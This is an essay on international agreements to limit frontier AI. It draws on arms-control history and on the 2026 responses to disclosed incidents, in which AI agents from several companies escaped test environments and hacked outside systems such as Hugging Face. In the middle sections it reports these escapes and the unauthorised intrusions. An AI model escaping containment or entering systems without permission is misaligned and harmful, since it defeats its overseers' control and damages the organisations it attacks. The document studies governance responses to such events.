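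The 1972 ban on biological weapons applied to something with more obvious military uses. It was early in that it came before genetic engineering, which could make these weapons much more dangerous, but Japan had already used them in China during the Second World War. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Governments signed the ban although it had no system of inspections.

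The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Boris Yeltsin's later admission that Moscow had broken the treaty. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme, wrote after moving to the United States that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Such a belief can keep a race going in an assurance game, where each side would rather stop but only if it trusts the other to stop as well. Soviet leaders may, however, have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

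Governments later tried to add inspections, but the talks failed. Daley attributes this partly to disputes over export controls and commercial secrets. He also notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors would have had to look closely at legitimate businesses. The ban still made biological weapons shameful, and most countries seem to have obeyed it. But it did not stop a superpower willing to cheat, which is the case that matters most for AI.

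In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Scharre and Lamberth think this ban has worked remarkably well, partly because it is so narrow. Armies can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which gives them much of the same military benefit. The ban also defines the weapon by its purpose, which has kept it relevant as lasers have changed.

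Early limits on more useful weapons have a worse record. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons and firing poison gas shells. They did not foresee how hard cities would be to defend against aircraft, and they forgot to ban gas released from canisters, which Germany used in the First World War.

Most of the early limits that lasted therefore required the countries involved to give up very little. The naval treaty of 1922 is the best counterexample, because it limited battleships, which were among the most valuable weapons of their day. The treaty's limits held until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave. The signatories had recently seen how expensive a naval race could be, but they acted without a new disaster.

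A ban on using AI to help terrorists make biological weapons would resemble the limits that involved little sacrifice. A cap on frontier training would involve much more. Its closest precedent is the naval treaty, which worked for about 14 years because cheating was visible. The largest AI data centres are about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but the work done inside them is easier to hide.

### Letting countries leave

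Governments unsure how AI will develop may be more willing to accept limits if they can get out later. Finke examined how eight earlier agreements or families of agreements could end, including the naval treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. None included conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had served its purpose.

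Finke proposes a five-year limit on training compute for China and the members of NATO. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions developers had to meet before governments relaxed the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

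Putting off the conditions for relaxing the limit makes sense because experts do not yet agree on how to show that powerful AI is safe. Simple conditions could also backfire. If governments promised to relax the limit after a period without AI incidents, somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. If they promised to relax it once there was a single global AI project that included a particular country, that country could prolong the limit by refusing to join.

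But a deadline also creates problems. Companies that expected the limit to end could use the last year to buy chips and prepare very large training runs. A government that wanted to race again could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to pass.

Under Finke's proposal, a country could also leave early, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. He has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so the members would have about that long to respond. He would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

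Like good inspections in the two-state game, the notice period would also make racing much less attractive to members, because their rivals would have time to start racing too. It would not restrain a country that was sure it would win and thought the danger was small.

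## What the AI incidents of 2026 led companies and governments to agree

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their systems had broken into other people's computers. The incidents did little damage, but they served as a warning because they made visible a danger that had been mostly theoretical. They were also the first real test for AI of the claim that limits are negotiated only after a threat is concrete.

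### What governments had already agreed

Governments had discussed the dangers of AI before there was much evidence of them. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but accepted no limits.

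American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want AI in charge of its missiles, and they set up no way to check that the other kept the promise.

General warnings and promises of human control therefore came before the incidents. If governments only repeated them in 2026, the incidents made little difference.

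### Agents that attacked outside systems

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems in July 2026, and more disclosures followed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models escaped the environments meant to contain them.

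The public learned of these events largely because the companies disclosed them. An AI system's escape from a test can look like an ordinary cyberattack to outsiders or go unnoticed, so such a warning can influence governments only if somebody reports it.

Earlier warnings may not have been enough even inside a company. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The claim that limits are negotiated only after a threat is concrete is about governments, but the executives' response looks like the same behaviour on a smaller scale.

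### The White House accord

On the day of that report, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only for systems that far exceed humans.

The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
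2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If they keep their word, an outside auditor and some board members will review controls that only employees might otherwise have seen. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also did not agree to stop training if the auditor finds that their controls have failed. A company should fix the problem, but can keep building a more capable model in the meantime.

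The text does not rule out later laws. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". But David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and he seemed to regard the matter as settled.

### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said the leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety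 channel*). The Chinese state news agency's announcement called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

The channel did not exist in 2024, and it covers incidents much like those of 2026. If a model escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt message could prevent a dangerous response, which was also the purpose of the 1963 hotline. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that American officials had announced plans for such a line before the two leaders met.

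A crisis channel is useful only if both sides know when to use it. Before the November talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the two governments still had to agree on a definition of a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. Chinese negotiators had told the account that time was short in September, so the specifics would have to wait (Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

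Little of this was public by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the official statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said a week earlier that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). His plans included no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*).

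### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

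Bessent described a more specific understanding about military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version is much broader, since it would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

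Either version goes further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both restrict how armed forces use AI without limiting how capable it becomes, so a model could still escape from its developer even if a human were involved in every military decision.

The month's main published results came from the leaders' meeting, and the separate AI dialogue is harder to follow. Five days after the leaders met, the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue's next session as scheduled for November, and proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system.

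Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their pending business is mostly trade, including tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce. They could use the meeting to define the guardrails or the rules for the incident channel, but neither government has promised to.

### Paris, the United Nations, London and Brussels

Other governments have mostly responded with declarations. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the Paris Call has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement leaves out the two governments with the most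 compute and one of the three leading developers.

World leaders had already called for restraint at the UN in September. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He cannot compel them to, and his term ends on 31 December.

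Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Unlike the Paris Call, the compact would go to a group that includes both the United States and China. But it is still a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

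Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers testing. If they are right, the Commission could do little about that stage of development, when many of the incidents happened.

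| Response in 2026 | Parties | What it adds | Force | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and dialogue, 25–26 September | United States, China | Warnings about AI incidents, talks on risks | Political promise | Public rules for alerts, any limit on development |
| White House accord, 29 September | US president, six companies | Four layers of internal and outside control | Voluntary | Penalties, a duty to stop training |
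| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries, ten companies | Shared alerts, some outside testing | Voluntary | Deadlines, risk limits, the US and China |
| Military AI understanding, 19 November | United States, China | Human involvement in at least major operations | Political promise | Definitions, verification |
| UN call, 23 November | Secretary-General, addressed to all countries | A one-year target for a global framework | None | The content of the framework |
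| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Proposed by Britain for the G20 | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks | None yet | Agreement by anyone else |
| Planned EU investigations, reported 4 December | European Commission, OpenAI, Anthropic | Scrutiny of how companies contain and test models | Legal | Rules for other countries' markets |

### Quick to talk, slow to limit

Governments acted faster than they had over nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on the hotline, while the United States and China agreed on an incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face attack, a far smaller shock. The companies acted even faster. Altman promised embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September.

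The new agreements provide for warnings, inspections by invited outsiders and human involvement in some decisions, but none limits how capable AI can become. A company could comply with every item in the table and still train the most powerful model it could afford. The agreements could make a later limit easier to agree on, because inspectors can enforce a cap on training only if they know what happens inside companies, and embedded evaluators are learning how to find out.

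One measure from these months does restrict capability, though it is not an agreement. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the United States tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The United States is trying to win the race by limiting China's AI and not its own, whatever effect the policy has on safety.

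The results support a weak form of the timing claim. A visible danger made governments and companies discuss that danger in more detail than before. It has not yet led to limits, as the stronger form of the claim predicts, but five months is a short time. After the Castle Bravo test in 1954, governments took more than four years to stop nuclear testing.

It is also doubtful that limits are negotiated only after a threat is concrete. The legal powers over general-purpose AI that the European Commission may now use come from a law the EU adopted in 2024, two years before the incidents. The EU gave up less by adopting it than the United States or China would have, since Europe had few frontier developers to restrain, but without that law the Commission would have had to start drafting one in 2026.

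### How Trump and Xi described the danger

A shared shock makes an agreement more likely when both governments draw the same conclusion from it, but Trump and Xi drew different ones. After the September summit, ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasted Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

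At APEC, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and promised to block any "globalist regulation" of it (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*). Xi asked the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

Bessent drew a third conclusion, that dangerous AI is a reason to race. He said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models. In September he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

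This fits the worst case in the game-theory example, where a state expects to win and does not think the race is very dangerous. Xi's words are weaker evidence of what China would accept. The country that is behind has more to gain from safety coordination, and Xi gives up nothing by asking for it while Trump refuses. Washington could find out whether he means it by proposing a limit that would also bind Chinese developers.

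### Summits, elections and share sales

The incidents were only one reason for what happened in the autumn. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, and trade gave them plenty of reasons to keep meeting. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their officials discussed AI during economic consultations before the September summit. Leaders at a summit want something to announce, and an incident channel was easier to agree on than chips or rare earths. Xi also gained standing from the meetings, according to analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), who thought Trump got little from the year's three summits.

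The United States held congressional elections on 3 November, five weeks after the White House accord. A voluntary agreement let Trump show voters that he had responded to the incidents without passing the rules he opposed. That would explain why he wanted an accord after calling Amodei's warnings a conspiracy. But no one has shown that the elections determined the accord's timing.

The companies also had to consider their investors. According to Basu, Anthropic outlined a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company that sells shares to the public can face lawsuits if it hides serious problems, so Anthropic had a legal reason as well as an ethical one to disclose incidents.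 It also had a reason to prefer an accord that reassured investors without reducing its growth.

What the agreements cover is better evidence of the incidents' influence than when they were made. The White House accord specifically covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways, which would be an odd provision if no model had done so. The incidents probably shaped the terms, while summits, elections and share sales help explain the timing and why the parties agreed to so little.

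### Whether to wait for a clearer warning

If the incidents of 2026 were too mild to produce limits, a worse one might. Andrea Miotti and Geoffrey Irving both think it would be reckless to wait for a worse incident. Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The figure, which he does not claim is precise, reflects basic disagreements about AI. He expects these to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

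In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so the estimates come down to personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes people better reasons than that when it restricts what they may do.

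Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, has some sympathy with this argument, though she strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk itself. Science has strict rules about what counts as evidence so that people with different prior beliefs can eventually agree, but the rules make it slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and Cotra thinks a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. If Irving is right about the next two to ten years, there isn't time to reach a consensus on AI this way.

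Irving and his opponents agree that his number is rough but disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Irving wants developers to stop while the question is open, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to hold off on costly restrictions until there is better evidence.

Some invented numbers help to show what waiting depends on. Suppose a strict limit costs 1 unit and prevents a catastrophe that would cost 100. A government that acts now pays 1. A government that waits pays for the limit only if a warning comes, but it suffers the catastrophe if the danger is real and no warning makes it act in time. If the risk is 10 per cent and there is an 80 per cent chance of a warning that works, waiting costs about 2.1 on average:

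10% × (80% × 1 + 20% × 100) = 2.08.

Waiting is the better choice only if an effective warning is likely enough:

| Risk of catastrophe without a limit | Chance of an effective warning needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 1% | Any chance at all |
| 10% | More than 91% |
| 50% | More than 99% |

If Irving's estimate of the risk is right, it makes sense to wait only if it is nearly certain that a warning will come and that leaders will respond to it. If the risk is 1 per cent, it makes sense to wait. Much of the disagreement about warnings is therefore about how large the risk is.

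The table is also based on the assumption that an early limit would hold, which many critics doubt. If governments that do not believe in the danger would break an early limit half the time, then at a 10 per cent risk the average loss from acting now is 6 units, which includes the burden of the limit and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Waiting would then be better if the chance of an effective warning were above about 40 per cent and a limit imposed after the warning held. The strongest argument for waiting is that a limit nobody respects is a burden and gives little protection, while a shock might lead to one that lasts.

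The events of 2026 weaken that case somewhat. A warning is effective only if it arrives in time, somebody discloses it, and leaders respond with a limit. The Hugging Face attack came in time and was disclosed, but leaders have not yet responded with a limit. A worse incident might lead them to set one, but it would probably involve a more capable system, so there would be less time left and a greater chance that nobody could stop it.

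### Limits agreed in advance

Governments can agree now on what they will do if a stated event occurs, rather than either setting a limit today or waiting to negotiate after the next shock. American stock exchanges have a rule of this kind. When the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether to halt it.

Such a commitment lets people who disagree about the danger sign the same text. A government that sees only a 5 per cent chance of the event can sign because it thinks it is unlikely to have to halt, while one that sees a 60 per cent chance gets protection if the event happens. Neither has to persuade the other first, which Washington and Beijing have so far failed to do.

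The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a trigger of this kind, known as the snapback. Any participant that thought Iran was seriously breaking the deal could notify the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no member could use its veto to protect Iran. Baruch had also tried to stop vetoes from protecting violators in 1946. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, as the drafters intended, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

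AI has no public measure like a stock index, so much depends on who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its safety framework can require a halt. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a subsequent Financial Times report that the company had dismantled the team that judged whether models had crossed such thresholds. OpenAI's announcement did not establish that the model had critical capabilities, and the company itself decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

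A better rule would start the halt whenever a developer cannot show that a model is below the threshold, and would let an outside body decide when the halt ends. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is a little like this, because expected progress is enough to meet it. Its November announcement therefore came early enough to be useful, but here too the company assessed itself.

Washington and Beijing already have an incident channel, which could carry the report that triggers a limit if they agree on the definitions that Yuyuan Tantian listed. They have not agreed on what would happen after such a report. They could, for example, promise that if an AI system operated outside its developer's control for more than a day, both countries would stop all training runs above a certain size for 60 days while a joint team of experts investigated. Each would need some way to check that the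 other had stopped, and known data centres are the easiest place to start.

Such an agreement would also create temptations. A developer that knew reporting an escape would halt its work might hide it, which is a reason to protect whistleblowers and put evaluators inside companies. A country that was behind might try to provoke an incident in a rival's laboratory. Hiding an escape or provoking an incident would gain them less if the halt applied to both countries and lasted weeks instead of years.

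The choice of triggering event matters as much. If the trigger is a disaster with many deaths, governments will again be waiting for proof before they act. If it is too minor, they will have to halt so often that they soon stop honouring the agreement. Containment failures like those companies reported in 2026 fall between the two. They have happened several times without doing great harm, and they are close to the danger that Irving and Miotti fear most.

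Governments may not honor even a well-chosen trigger. By the time it is met, AI will be more valuable than when they signed, and the leading country will have more to lose by stopping. Keeping a promise to stop for 60 days would still be easier than negotiating one during a crisis.
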